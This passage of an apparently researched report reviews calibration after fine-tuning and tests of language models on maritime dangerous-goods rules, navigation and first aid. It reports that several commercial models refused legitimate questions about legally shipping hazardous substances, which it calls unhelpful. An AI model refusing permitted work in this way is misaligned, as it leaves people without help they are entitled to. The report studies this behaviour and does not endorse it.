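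ECE does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, or whether its confidence helps to find errors. If the same model had given all 200 answers at 65% confidence, its ECE would be zero, because 130 of them are right, but its confidence would not help to find the 70 wrong ones. To measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, researchers use AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Chance level is 0.5. The overconfident model in the example scores about 0.55, so its confidence is also a poor guide to which answers are wrong.

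### Familiar facts and overconfidence

Wang and colleagues at Beihang University tested whether overconfidence depends on what a model already knows. They took questions from OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice test of elementary science, and used Gekhman and colleagues' method to sort them by how well the model knew the answers. They used the Highly Known questions as known and the Unknown ones as unknown, and left out the two groups in between. They then fine-tuned Llama3-8B on each of six equal-sized training sets, in which the share of known questions rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points.

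Calibration worsened as the share of known questions rose, and the first fifth of known questions was enough to start the decline. Accuracy showed no clear trend. The same pattern appeared on two tests outside the training set, one of harder school science and one of mathematics. It also appeared when the researchers trained on mathematics or medical exam questions, used three other models of up to 13 billion parameters, or trained all the weights instead of using LoRA.

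In the model trained on known questions, test accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps, but confidence kept rising until it averaged above 85% for both right and wrong answers. In the model trained on unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together. By step 600, the AUROC was 0.77 for the first model and 0.85 for the second.

The training loss suggests why. If a model already gives the right answer a probability of 0.8, the loss is −log 0.8, or 0.22. Raising the probability to 0.99 cuts the loss to 0.01 but leaves the answer unchanged. When the model already answers most examples correctly, training can do little except make it more confident, and the added confidence carries over to questions it gets wrong. With an unknown example, training must first change which answer the model ranks highest, so it can also improve accuracy.

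Small training sets may add to the problem. Llama3-8B had an ECE of 20.5% after standard fine-tuning on the small version of Winogrande, a commonsense reasoning test, which has 580 examples, and 14.8% after training on a version with 2,258. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) also reports that the small version was the benchmark most prone to overconfidence in its tests of Llama-2-7B. A set of a few hundred first-aid questions would be about as small, though neither paper tested one.

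Wang and colleagues also built a remedy, CogCalib, which restrains confidence only on facts the model had learned before fine-tuning. After a short warm-up in which the model learns the style of the answers, the software labels each training example as known if its loss is below a threshold, which is updated during training. Unknown examples get the ordinary loss, to which the software adds a penalty against overconfidence if the example is known. In one version the penalty is label smoothing, which sets the target for the right token at about 90% instead of 100%, so that raising confidence further no longer reduces the loss. The table gives the results of that version on Llama3-8B, in percent.

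| Training and test questions | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, CogCalib | ECE, standard | ECE, CogCalib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 84.8 | 85.6 | 11.2 | 2.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 81.4 | 81.6 | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| Winogrande, small | 78.0 | 80.1 | 20.5 | 8.9 |
| Winogrande, medium | 84.5 | 84.5 | 14.8 | 4.1 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 90.1 | 90.2 | 9.5 | 2.0 |

On average, CogCalib cut the ECE of Llama3-8B by 57% compared with standard fine-tuning, with little or no loss of accuracy. It was less effective on unfamiliar subjects. After training on OpenBookQA, the model had an ECE of 23.4% on psychology questions, which the three versions of CogCalib reduced to between 9.5% and 14.8%. CogCalib was also less accurate at separating known from unknown examples when answers were open-ended, sorting about 84% correctly, compared with about 99% of multiple-choice examples.

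Temperature scaling, a simpler and older correction, made calibration much worse outside the training field. It leaves the model's weights alone and rescales all its probabilities by one number, which the developer chooses on held-out questions. For a model trained on open-ended medical questions, using the number chosen on such questions raised the ECE from 16.5% to 36.8% on multiple-choice health questions and from 22.6% to 34.2% on law questions. The change of question format may account for part of the increase. Still, a developer who corrects a cargo adviser's confidence on cargo questions can't assume that the correction will work when a sailor asks about a burn.

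### Whether known facts are safe to train on

Gekhman and colleagues advised developers to filter out facts that the base model does not know, because learning them leads the model to hallucinate. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the remaining facts makes a model overconfident. Filtering may therefore make a model wrong less often but also less likely to show uncertainty when it is wrong.

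These results are compatible because one concerns how often the model is wrong and the other concerns how closely its confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose a model trained on known facts gets 80 of 100 answers right, with 95% confidence in every answer, while a model trained on new facts gets 60 right, with 62% confidence in every answer. The first model's ECE is 15% and the second's is only 2%, but the second makes twice as many errors. If an app sends the user to the manual whenever confidence is below 90%, it shows 20 wrong answers from the first model and no answers from the second, so the second model causes no errors but gives no help. If the app shows every answer without its confidence, the model trained on known facts is safer.

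The tests also differed. Gekhman and colleagues asked models to recall facts unaided, after up to 50 passes through the data. OpenBookQA is multiple-choice, so a model can get better at choosing the right answer without recalling anything new. This may explain why accuracy rose in the Beihang experiments when the researchers removed known examples, which otherwise seems at odds with Gekhman and colleagues' results.

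However, removing known examples did not reliably fix calibration. When Wang and colleagues deleted 25% of them, calibration improved on ARC-Challenge but worsened on OpenBookQA. Their experiments leave out the Maybe Known facts, which had given Gekhman and colleagues the best accuracy. If the explanation from the training formula is right, these facts should cause less overconfidence than Highly Known ones, because the model still has some answers to correct. They would then be the best choice for both accuracy and calibration, but this prediction needs testing.

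The claim that new facts improve calibration rests on a comparison between fine-tuned models, so it does not mean that learning new facts leaves a model better calibrated than it was before. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B facts about 200 invented authors. The model's accuracy on questions about them rose from 53.5% to 83.5%, but its score fell by 19.6 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge in 57 subjects, and by 13.9 points on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. It also became worse at recognising hallucinated answers.

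Much of this damage came from how the model was learning and not from the facts themselves. Prashant and colleagues repeated the training with a step size that shrinks when the loss is high:

step size = κ / √loss

where κ is a constant. If the loss falls from 4 to 1, the step size doubles. The model therefore moves cautiously at the start, when the examples are most surprising and each step could do the most harm. It learned the authors equally well (83.3%), lost 0.8 points on MMLU and 2.6 on TruthfulQA, and kept its calibration better than the model with standard training. For an organisation that has to teach new rules, this is a more practical answer than filtering them out, although an invented author's biography is a much simpler thing to learn than a stowage rule with exceptions.

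### Calibration before and after fine-tuning

In direct comparisons of the same model before and after fine-tuning, calibration sometimes worsened and sometimes improved. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) covers a medical model that answers questions about images. On chest X-rays from a collection outside its training data, the model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 15.9% before fine-tuning. LoRA on all 34 layers raised the ECE to 26.9% and lowered accuracy from 78.7% to 66.2%. LoRA on selected layers reduced the ECE to 11.1% and raised accuracy to 91.4%.

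Fine-tuning can also lower a model's confidence without improving its accuracy. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) reports this effect in Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a well-calibrated model. After LoRA training on Arabic, the model's probabilities spread out but did not shift towards the right answers, and its accuracy hardly changed.

*Confident in a Confidence Score*, by Flores, Spinoso di-Piano and Cheung (2026), reports the broadest comparison. They fine-tuned six models, from the small BART Base to the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, on translation into Afrikaans, reading comprehension and school mathematics. They tested 12 confidence scores on each pairing of model and task, for a total of 216 combinations. Because a translation can be partly right, they used the prediction-rejection ratio instead of ECE. To calculate it, the software discards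 answers in order of confidence, lowest first, and tracks the quality of those that remain. A ratio of 1 means the order was ideal, 0 means it was no better than random, and a negative ratio means it was worse than random.

By the paper's count, calibration worsened after fine-tuning in 112 combinations and improved in 104. Of these, 43 losses and 47 gains were statistically significant. The even split is less informative than it looks because some scores, such as token entropy, rise when the model is less sure, so a real improvement appears with a minus sign. For BART on reading comprehension, the ratio changed by +0.626 for token probability and by −0.638 for token entropy, and the paper seems to count one as a gain and the other as a loss.

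After fine-tuning, token probability ranked answers better in all six models on reading comprehension and in five of six on translation, but worse in four of six on mathematics. Some of the improvement probably came from the models learning what the task was, since several had not been trained for it. Flores and colleagues also compared the first epoch with the final model and found declines in 110 of the 216 combinations, but only two were statistically significant.

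Even so, calibration was not stable during training. The ratio dropped by as much as 0.290 from one epoch to the next, and the score that worked best early in training was not always the best later. If a developer checks calibration at one epoch and releases the model from another, the result may therefore not apply to the released model. The number of training examples, which ranged from 100 to 2,000, made a significant difference in 31 combinations.

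Flores and colleagues then compared individual reading comprehension answers from Llama 3.1 8B between the first epoch and the end of training. 51% of the answers gained confidence but lost quality, while 12% did the reverse. In one example, the model at first gave the correct answer, that lightning can strike twice in the same place, with a confidence of 0.39. After fine-tuning, it answered that lightning never does, with a confidence of 0.70. When they measured confidence by agreement among samples, they report underconfidence instead. But the score they used for agreement goes up when the samples disagree, so this finding may be another effect of the reversed sign.

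On reading comprehension and mathematics, confidence also rose slightly with a question's similarity to the training examples. Questions about different cargoes share much of their wording, so a model could give a confident answer about a rare cargo even if it has learned nothing about that cargo.

The researchers fine-tuned the six models on part of TruthfulQA and used the confidence scores to pick out correct answers to the rest. When the score was token probability, the AUROC after training ranged from 0.47 to 0.64. An app that used token probability to decide which answers to show would do little better than chance, and slightly worse than chance with Llama 3.1 8B.

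*The Magic Correlations* (2026) reports that fine-tuning largely preserves a pattern in models' confidence that is set during pretraining, the initial training on general text. In science tasks, models tended to be more confident where they performed better, with a correlation of about 0.8. In commonsense tasks the correlation was negative, so models tended to be more confident where they performed worse. An average over many subjects would hide this difference, which is a reason to measure calibration separately for each kind of question users will ask.

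### Overconfidence in chat models

Developers often fine-tune a model that its maker has already trained to follow instructions and hold a conversation. That model can be badly overconfident before any domain training begins. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of six open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on four-option MMLU questions.

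Instruction tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 13.1 points. Adding the chat template, the fixed markers that separate the user's messages from the model's, raised accuracy by another 1.1 points and ECE by another 2.7. Average ECE rose from about 6% to 22% over both steps. Llama 3.1 70B did best, with ECE rising from 5.7% to 10.9%. Gemma 3 4B rose from 6.2% to 42.1%, and Qwen3 4B from 4.3% to 24.2%. These two are the smallest models in the comparison and the closest in size to those that developers put on phones.

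"Instruction tuning" here means everything the maker does after pretraining, which usually includes rewarding answers that people prefer. The result therefore does not show the effect of training on a few thousand more examples from one field. *BaseCal* (2026) lists several proposed causes of overconfidence at this stage, including the overlap with known facts that Wang and colleagues describe, reward systems that favour confident answers, and preference training that concentrates probability on a single reply. Of these, only the first applies directly to ordinary supervised fine-tuning on question-answer pairs.

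Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked the models to rate how likely each of the four options was to be right, one at a time. When the instruction-tuned models gave percentages in the chat format, their expected calibration error (ECE) was between 41% and 71%. Only one of the four options is right, so the ratings should add up to about 100%. When the software presented each option as the model's own answer, the average total was between 198% and 315%, depending on how the researchers asked.

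The models were less confident in the same option when it appeared as a suggestion from the user. Average confidence fell by 16 percentage points when measured with P(True), by 18 when the models gave percentages and by 27 when they used phrases such as "very high". Developers can use this effect to correct a model's confidence without retraining, by having the software present the model's answer as the user's and ask how likely it is to be right. The correction improved calibration in most cases and also worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The researchers tested it on the versions released by the models' makers, so a developer would still have to test it after domain training.

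A model can also learn to estimate its own accuracy. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, the correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73 after training for that purpose. Part of the gain may come from a change of method, because the trained estimate came from the model's internal activity and the untrained one from its words. The training target also affects the result. If a model gives the same answer nine times in ten on questions that it gets right seven times in ten, training it to report how often its answers agree will teach it to say 90%. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* reports this problem in GPT-4.1-mini and finds that training on the observed accuracy, 70% in the example, reduced it. For a cargo adviser, that training requires a large set of questions with verified answers, and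 *BaseCal* notes that corrections learned from such sets transfer poorly to other material.

### What TruthfulQA scores show about small models

The models in most of these experiments have at least 4 billion parameters, but some offline advisers are smaller. *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) covers three models of 1.1 to 2.6 billion parameters, fine-tuned on healthcare, legal and finance questions. The experiment had 216 runs, with two versions of the data, four training methods and three repeats of each combination. The results below come from ordinary QLoRA training on the unaltered data.

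| Model | TruthfulQA score before | After healthcare | After legal | After finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1B | 0.374 | 0.367 | 0.370 | 0.355 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.531 | 0.462 | 0.523 | 0.475 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.434 | 0.408 | 0.456 | 0.456 |

Gemma-2 2B, the best of the three models before fine-tuning, lost 0.069 after healthcare training and 0.056 after finance training. Llama 3.2 1B gained about 0.02 from legal and finance data but lost 0.026 on healthcare, the field closest to first aid. Gemma's losses were much larger than the variation between repeated runs, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. Llama's gains were only about twice that variation.

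Paramkusham calls this score "factual calibration". For each question, the test lists several true and several false answers and records the share of the model's probability that falls on the true ones. This does not compare confidence with accuracy. Suppose one model puts all its probability on true answers for seven questions in ten and all of it on false answers for the other three, while another puts 70% on true answers for every question. Both score 0.70, although only the first is ever completely certain of false answers. A lower score shows that the model has moved towards common misconceptions, which is a warning sign in an adviser. The score does not show whether the model knows its own field, because the questions are about general knowledge, or whether a long answer has left out a step.

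In the second version of the data, Paramkusham altered about 60% of the examples, mainly by inserting misleading sentences into the questions. This changed TruthfulQA scores by 0.01 at most. Most of the altered examples kept their correct answers, so the result does not show that training on false answers would have as little effect.

The study also measured how often the models went along with 200 harmful requests. The software counted a reply as a refusal if it contained one of 24 phrases, such as "I cannot". Llama 3.2 1B often wrote its refusals with a curly apostrophe, as in "I can’t", but the list used straight ones, so the software missed them. The first version of the paper therefore reported that legal training had raised the model's rate of non-refusal from 13% to 70%. When Paramkusham corrected the apostrophes and scored the same replies again, the rate rose from 8.5% to 10.2%.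 A test that searches an advisory model's replies for "I don't know" or "I can't confirm that" could miss those phrases for the same reason and wrongly classify a cautious model as reckless.

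## Tests of language models on shipping rules and navigation

Most of the published evidence on how well language models answer questions about shipping comes from developers who tested their own maritime models. In 2026 NCB Hazcheck, a British company that sells dangerous-goods training and checking software, tested 13 models on the IMDG Code, including Llamarine. Llamarine's developers had reported that it beat leading general models on maritime questions, but NCB Hazcheck's test gave a very different result.

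### Llamarine's lead on its own benchmark

Aitomatic, an AI company, and Furuno Electric, a maker of radar and sonar, built Llamarine from Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 70B. Nguyen and colleagues first continued the model's general training on 117 maritime books and 901 research papers, then fine-tuned it with QLoRA on question-answer pairs generated by OpenAI models. About four-fifths of the pairs covered operations and regulations.

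The benchmark used to test Llamarine has 1,065 questions. Of these, 400 came from the same process that generated the training questions, and 665 came from users of Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer website. GPT-4o graded the answers for clarity, practicality, brevity, logical flow, suitability for an expert reader and use of examples, but not for factual accuracy. The six grades add up to 25.07 for Llamarine, 21.82 for its base model and 23.00 for the newer Llama 3.3 70B. In a separate comparison with commercial models, Llamarine scored 24.76, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 22.08 and GPT-4o 21.85.

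Nguyen and colleagues conclude that Llamarine is better than general models at assessing risk and complying with maritime rules. GPT-4o's grades don't support this, because an answer can be clear, brief and full of examples and still be wrong. Llamarine was also trained on answers written by OpenAI models, so it may have picked up a style that GPT-4o grades highly, although GPT-4o gave its own answers lower grades than Llamarine's. The researchers write that leading maritime experts evaluated the model, but all the scores they report come from GPT-4o.

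Nguyen and colleagues also print answers from Llamarine, GPT-4o and Claude to a question about a ship approaching on a crossing course from the left (port) side, and present Llamarine's as the most practical. All three advise the officer to keep course and speed at first and to watch the other ship. Llamarine adds exact distances, which the international collision regulations do not set. For example, it treats a closest approach of less than 0.5 nautical miles as a close-quarters situation. GPT-4o's answer includes a warning not to turn to port, towards the other ship. Llamarine's longer answer leaves out this warning, though it suggests slowing down or turning to starboard if the danger grows.

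The AI Alliance, the industry group that supported the project, promotes Llamarine's advice as "deterministic, regulation-compliant, and operationally sound". A deterministic model gives the same answer whenever it gets the same question, which makes it easier to test. But that answer can still be wrong, such as a recommendation to stow acetylene below deck.

### Other developers' comparisons

Chin ran a cleaner before-and-after test of MarineSparkLM-4B, using 20 questions from documents that were not in the fine-tuning examples. Chin graded each answer by hand, giving up to two points each for accuracy, staying on the subject and specific detail, so the maximum total for each was 40. Fine-tuning raised the score for staying on the subject from 24 to 40 and for specific detail from 14 to 31, but accuracy only from 3 to 8. The fine-tuned model sounded much more like a marine engineer but still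 got most of its facts wrong. The accuracy scores may be too low, because some questions could not be answered without the source document.

Chin fine-tuned a marine version of a general model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. On the same 20 questions, the general model scored 56 out of 120 points, the marine base model 41 and Chin's fine-tuned model 79. When the software supplied a passage that did not contain the answer, the general model often declined to answer instead of making something up. Chin did not count these refusals, but they suggest that marine training had made the models more likely to guess.

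In one of Chin's comparisons, an automatic score ranked the base model above a version trained further on marine documents, but grading by hand reversed the order. The score measured how closely each answer resembled a reference answer. The base model had written the reference answers, so its own phrasing probably raised its score. Developers run the same risk whenever one of the models they are testing writes the reference answers.

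Ren, Chen and Weng built MARTIAN, a 14-billion-parameter model for a ship's own computer, and fine-tuned it on 21,800 examples with worked reasoning. They tested it on multiple-choice questions based on the skills of an officer in charge of a watch. The fine-tuned model got 73.23% right, or 81.16% with retrieval. On the collision regulations it scored 78.53%, higher than the general-purpose 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5. With retrieval it scored 77.36% on the regulations, a difference that could be chance in a test of a few hundred questions. A small fine-tuned model can therefore beat a much larger general one in a narrow subject, at least on multiple-choice questions.

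In Navigation-GPT, a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model proposes a manoeuvre, a general 72-billion-parameter model reviews it, and separate calculation tools work out how close the ships will pass and when. Ma and colleagues compared this system with GPT-4o and a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in simulated encounters. Without the calculation tools, GPT-4o and DeepSeek kept turning to avoid a collision after the danger had passed. With the tools, they performed about as well as Navigation-GPT, so most of its advantage came from the tools rather than fine-tuning. Navigation-GPT was still faster, taking about 15 seconds per decision compared with 58 for DeepSeek, and it used more standard navigational language.

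The simulations used a lenient standard for safety. In one head-on encounter that Ma and colleagues count as a success, the ships passed 0.16 nautical miles (about 300 metres) apart, roughly the length of the simulated tanker. In another test, fishing nets suddenly appeared to starboard. The fine-tuned model recommended its usual turn to starboard, but the general model overrode it and advised slowing down or stopping. Experienced captains also reviewed 500 of the system's outputs, but Ma and colleagues don't report a score.

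Platt and Nayak fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to count ships, calculate speeds and predict positions from records of ship movements supplied with each question. The model got 75 of 100 answers right when they graded by hand and 354 of 500 (70.8%) when software graded the answers. An answer counted as right if every number was within 10% of the reference. For a ship at latitude 34° north, near Los Angeles, a 10% error in latitude is about 200 nautical miles. GPT-4o and o3-mini had written the reference answers, so the model may also have received credit for repeating their mistakes. Platt and Nayak did not test a larger model or the untuned Qwen model on these questions, though they conclude that small models can match the accuracy of larger ones.

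### An outside test of the dangerous-goods rules

Thomas, Shum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance*, introduced DGEval, a set of 1,678 questions on the IMDG Code. They took the questions from NCB Hazcheck's training courses and from its copy of the Dangerous Goods List, the Code's table of more than 3,000 entries. The test has four sections:

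- *Multiple choice* (520 questions): exam questions from the courses, most with four options and one right answer.
- *Open questions* (360): the same questions without the options, except those that make no sense without them.
- *List lookup* (485): recalling an entry's number, name or other details, such as its stowage category.
- *Regulatory recall* (313): naming the chapter and section of the Code that contain the answer to a question.

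The researchers ran the 13 models in April and May 2026. They tested many of them at several "thinking" levels, which control how much a model reasons before it answers, for a total of 35 combinations of model and level. The table shows selected models at their highest tested level, with scores in percent. The last five are open-weight.

| Model | Multiple choice | Open questions | List lookup | Regulatory recall |
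|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.8 | 86.0 | 89.6 | 36.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 90.7 | 79.2 | 82.7 | 30.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.1 | 78.8 | 83.7 | 20.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 66.2 | 44.1 | 23.3 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 59.5 | 41.9 | 17.7 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36.3 | 39.2 | 23.0 | 6.6 |
| Llamarine 70B | 35.7 | 40.7 | 20.0 | 3.4 |
| Gemma 4 4B | 37.8 | 22.1 | 16.0 | 2.9 |

No open-weight model reached the 75% pass mark that NCB Hazcheck sets for its trainees. The smallest models, which are the most likely to fit on a phone, did especially badly. Gemma 4 4B scored 47.3% on multiple choice with thinking off and 37.8% with it on. Llama 3.2 3B scored 14.6%, below the roughly 25% expected from guessing. Software extracted the chosen option from each reply, so Llama's low score may be partly due to replies in the wrong format.

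Llamarine scored about the same as Llama 3.3 70B. On multiple choice, they differed by about three questions out of 520, and each model answered each question only once, so a repeat could reverse their order. The comparison can't isolate the effect of maritime training, because Llamarine is based on the older Llama 3.1 70B, which DGEval did not include. The training could have raised the older model to the level of the newer one, made no difference or made it worse. The result shows that training on maritime books in general did not make Llamarine a usable adviser on dangerous goods. There is also some doubt about which copies of the model people are testing. Chin left Llamarine out of a comparison partly because the only copy that turned up was a third-party upload of unverified origin.

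Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 beat the estimated human baseline of 83.8% on multiple choice. The baseline comes from the recorded scores of NCB Hazcheck's trainees, who can take a test as often as they like. Thomas and colleagues therefore kept only each trainee's first recorded attempt at each test, which lowered the average from 88.4% to 87.7%. The company's system does not record scores below 75%, so they fitted a curve to the recorded scores to estimate the missing ones, which they put at about 21% of the total. This lowered the average to 83.8%.

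The trainees, who ranged from newcomers to experienced staff, took the tests straight after the lesson, so their scores probably overstate what they would remember later. The human average also leaves out the danger weights used in the models' scores. Most importantly, both the trainees and the models answered from memory. An officer at work can look things up in the Code, so beating this baseline does not show that a model is more reliable than an officer who does so.

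Regulatory recall was the hardest section, with an average of 14.2% across the 35 combinations. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro named the right part of the Code little more than a third of the time. An officer who doubts an answer needs to know where to check it. A wrong reference slows checking by sending the officer to the wrong page, and this delay is C in the earlier calculation.

Six of the seven authors work for NCB Hazcheck, which has a commercial interest in the subject. They recommend verifying a model's answers against the Code or a certified compliance system, a kind of product the company sells. They keep the questions and answers private so that developers can't train models on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking the answers. The company's own experts reviewed 22 randomly chosen lookup questions. The results may still be correct, and Gemini's high scores suggest that the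 researchers weren't trying to discredit language models, but an independent repeat would be valuable.

### Stowage and segregation

On multiple-choice questions, the models did best on classification and documents, averaging 82% to 85% on the easiest topics. They averaged only about 50% on stowage and on segregation, which is keeping incompatible cargoes apart. The lookup section shows the same weakness in more detail. The scores below are averages across all the models.

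| Detail in the Dangerous Goods List | What it tells the crew | Average score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Marine pollutant | whether the cargo harms aquatic life | 80.5 |
| Primary hazard class | the main type of danger | 74.3 |
| Packing group | how dangerous it is, from I to III | 71.0 |
| Stowage code | conditions such as keeping clear of heat | 39.8 |
| Stowage category | whether it may go on deck or below | 36.1 |
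| Segregation code | what to keep it apart from | 25.5 |
| Segregation group | which family of substances it belongs to | 18.4 |

The acetylene question is about a stowage category, which is one of five letters, A to E. A random guess would be right 20% of the time, so an average of 36.1% is not much better. Gemini 3.1 Pro got every hazard class right but only 51.5% of the stowage codes. An error in a stowage code can leave out a vital condition, as in the earlier lithium battery example.

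Thomas and colleagues suggest that models have seen few lists of stowage and segregation codes, because the official Code is a paid publication and most free guidance only summarises it. If so, fine-tuning an open-weight model on these codes would mostly teach it new facts. Gekhman and colleagues found that learning new facts made a model worse at recalling old ones. DGEval did not include a model fine-tuned specifically on dangerous goods, so it does not show whether such training would work.

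The researchers also grouped the multiple-choice scores by job. Most models did best on questions for people who pack cargo and worse on questions for those who load or operate ships. Claude Sonnet 4.6, at its highest thinking level, scored 82.3% for packers, 70.8% for ship loaders and 73.5% for ship operators. Its overall score of 75.5% would pass, but its scores for the two shipboard jobs would not. Llamarine scored 43.0% for packers and about 33% for each of the shipboard jobs. Because the job scores regroup the same questions, they reflect the weakness on stowage and segregation but are not separate evidence of it.

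A packer's mistake can also endanger people later in the cargo's journey. If someone packs two incompatible substances in one container, the ship's crew may be at risk for the whole voyage without knowing. DGEval tests one rule at a time, so it can't measure how an early mistake affects later decisions.

### How an average can hide a dangerous weakness

Suppose a test covers ten topics with ten questions each. Nine topics concern documents and one concerns segregation. Model A gets 90% right in every topic. Model B gets 98% right on documents but only 18% on segregation. Both average 90%, since

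0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 18 = 90.

If a mistake in a document costs 100 to correct and a segregation mistake costs 5,000, Model A's nine document mistakes and one segregation mistake cost 5,900 in total. Model B makes about two document mistakes and eight segregation mistakes, which cost about 41,000. That is about seven times as much, but the average score does not reflect the difference.

DGEval tries to reduce this problem by giving dangerous topics more weight. Two of the company's experts rated each topic from 1 to 10, and the score for a section is

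Score = Σ wₛ × qₛ

where qₛ is the model's average score on topic s and wₛ is that topic's rating divided by the sum of all the ratings. The experts gave documentation a 6 and segregation within a container a 10. With those ratings, Model A in the example still scores 90%, while Model B drops to 85.5%. The weights put the models in the right order, but a gap of 4.5 points gives little idea of how much more harm Model B would do.

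Stowage and segregation count for little in the lookup section. An entry's number and name each make up a quarter of the score. For the other half, the experts rated the remaining details separately and gave the hazard class a 10, the stowage category, stowage code and segregation code a 2 each, and the segregation group a 1. The four stowage and segregation details make up only about 9% of the score. A model could get all of them wrong and still score about 91%, so a high lookup score is not evidence that it knows where to put the cargo. It does make sense to give the number and name a lot of weight, because a person who looks up the wrong entry will get the wrong details too.

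Thomas and colleagues warn against choosing a model by its overall score, and their figures support this. A shipping company would do better to set a minimum score for each dangerous topic, so that good results on documents can't make up for failures on segregation.

### The effect of answer options and web search

People at work usually ask open questions, and several open-weight models did much worse on these than on multiple choice. Gemma 4 31B fell from 66.2% to 44.1%, and Qwen3.6 35B, without thinking, fell from 60.2% to 36.2%. These models could often recognise a right answer but not produce it. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell by about 10 points at its low and high thinking levels, but Claude Opus 4.7 and Llamarine scored higher on open questions. The two sections used different questions and grading methods, which could explain some of the changes.

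Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, graded the open answers as correct, partly correct or incorrect. Two NCB Hazcheck experts reviewed 100 of its grades, and one accepted 74% and the other 71%. Their review used a different scale, from 1 to 5, and covered clarity and relevance as well as accuracy, so it gives little indication of how often the grader marked a wrong answer as correct. The grader may also have been biased towards Gemini 3.1 Pro, although Gemini 3.1 Pro also led on the three sections that Gemini 2.5 Flash did not grade.

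Thomas and colleagues tried web search with three of the smaller commercial models. Scores are in percent.

| Model | Lookup, no search | Lookup, search | Multiple choice, no search | Multiple choice, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 32.2 | 81.9 | 53.6 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67.9 | 87.8 | 65.9 | 72.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7 | 69.3 | 57.9 | 51.0 |

Search helped most with lookups, probably because versions of the Dangerous Goods List are available online. The gain was very large for GPT-5.4 Mini but small for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose running cost rose 538-fold. On multiple choice, search improved one model, made one worse and hardly affected the third. Many of those questions require combining several rules, so finding a relevant page is not enough to answer them.

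The gains don't show that search fixes the weakness on stowage and segregation. GPT-5.4 Mini's lookup score rose by 49.6 points, but the four stowage and segregation details can account for at most 9 of those points. A model on a ship without an internet connection also can't search the web.

DGEval is also a weak test for outdated answers, such as last year's rule for lithium batteries. Thomas and colleagues based it on the Code's current amendment, but they drew the questions from a general exam bank. The company keeps most questions about recent changes in a separate refresher course.

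### Wrong answers and refusals

DGEval does not measure confidence, and it scores a refusal as zero, the same as a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 refused four questions on safety grounds, including some about pathogens and toxic gases. GPT-5.5 refused one about nitroglycerin. Those refusals were unhelpful, because the questions were about shipping the substances legally. But under the same rule, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which got about half of the stowage codes wrong, would have scored no higher if it had answered "I don't know" to the ones it missed.

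## Tests of small fine-tuned models in first aid and farming

Researchers have fine-tuned and tested small models for first aid and farming, where a wrong answer can also injure someone. Some improved a great deal, but none gave advice that was safe to follow without checking it.

### A first-aid adviser on a phone

Salvi and colleagues trained their first-aid model, HandsOnAid, on 4,441 of the 5,550 FirstAidQA pairs. They tested it on 41 new emergency questions written with help from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Eleven of the questions describe life-threatening situations. The reference answers follow the guidelines of the Australian and New Zealand Committee on Resuscitation (ANZCOR). One medical professional checked the answers in two rounds and rated the revised answers 4.0 out of 5 for both accuracy and safety.

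The marking scheme runs from 0 to 5:

- *5*: correct, complete and clear enough for a person to follow alone.
- *4*: safe, with small gaps.
- *3*: one or two important steps are missing.
- *2*: too general or incomplete.
- *1*: dangerous or misleading.
- *0*: wrong or empty.

An answer that breaks any of twelve safety rules can score no more than 1, however good the rest of it is. Violations include advice to give water to an unconscious person, pull out an object embedded in a wound, or rely on pressure alone after it has clearly failed to stop bleeding from a limb.

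Four language models acted as judges and marked every reply: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3. The researchers left out Google's Gemini because it is related to Gemma, the model under test. Each judge saw the question, the reference answer and the marking scheme, but not which version of the model had replied. The researchers also hid 45 control answers among the real ones. All four judges scored every control in the expected range and caught all six planted dangerous instructions. Those six covered only five of the twelve safety rules, and a planted error may be easier to spot than one a model makes itself.

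| Version | Mean score, all 41 questions | Mean score, 11 life-threatening questions | Answers flagged as unsafe by at least one judge | Share of scores that were 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.26 | 1.11 | 16 | 64.6% |
| Fine-tuned | 2.34 | 1.98 | 9 | 25.0% |
| Fine-tuned, with retrieval | 2.51 | 2.16 | 8 | 13.4% |

Fine-tuning raised the mean score by 1.08 points. It improved the answers to 34 questions and made five worse, and every judge recorded a gain of at least 0.90. But the base model started so low that the fine-tuned model was still a poor adviser. Its mean score of 2.34 falls between "too general or incomplete" and "one or two important steps are missing". At least one judge flagged 22% of the answers as unsafe, and with only 41 questions the true rate could be from about 12% to 37%. The model did worst on the life-threatening questions.

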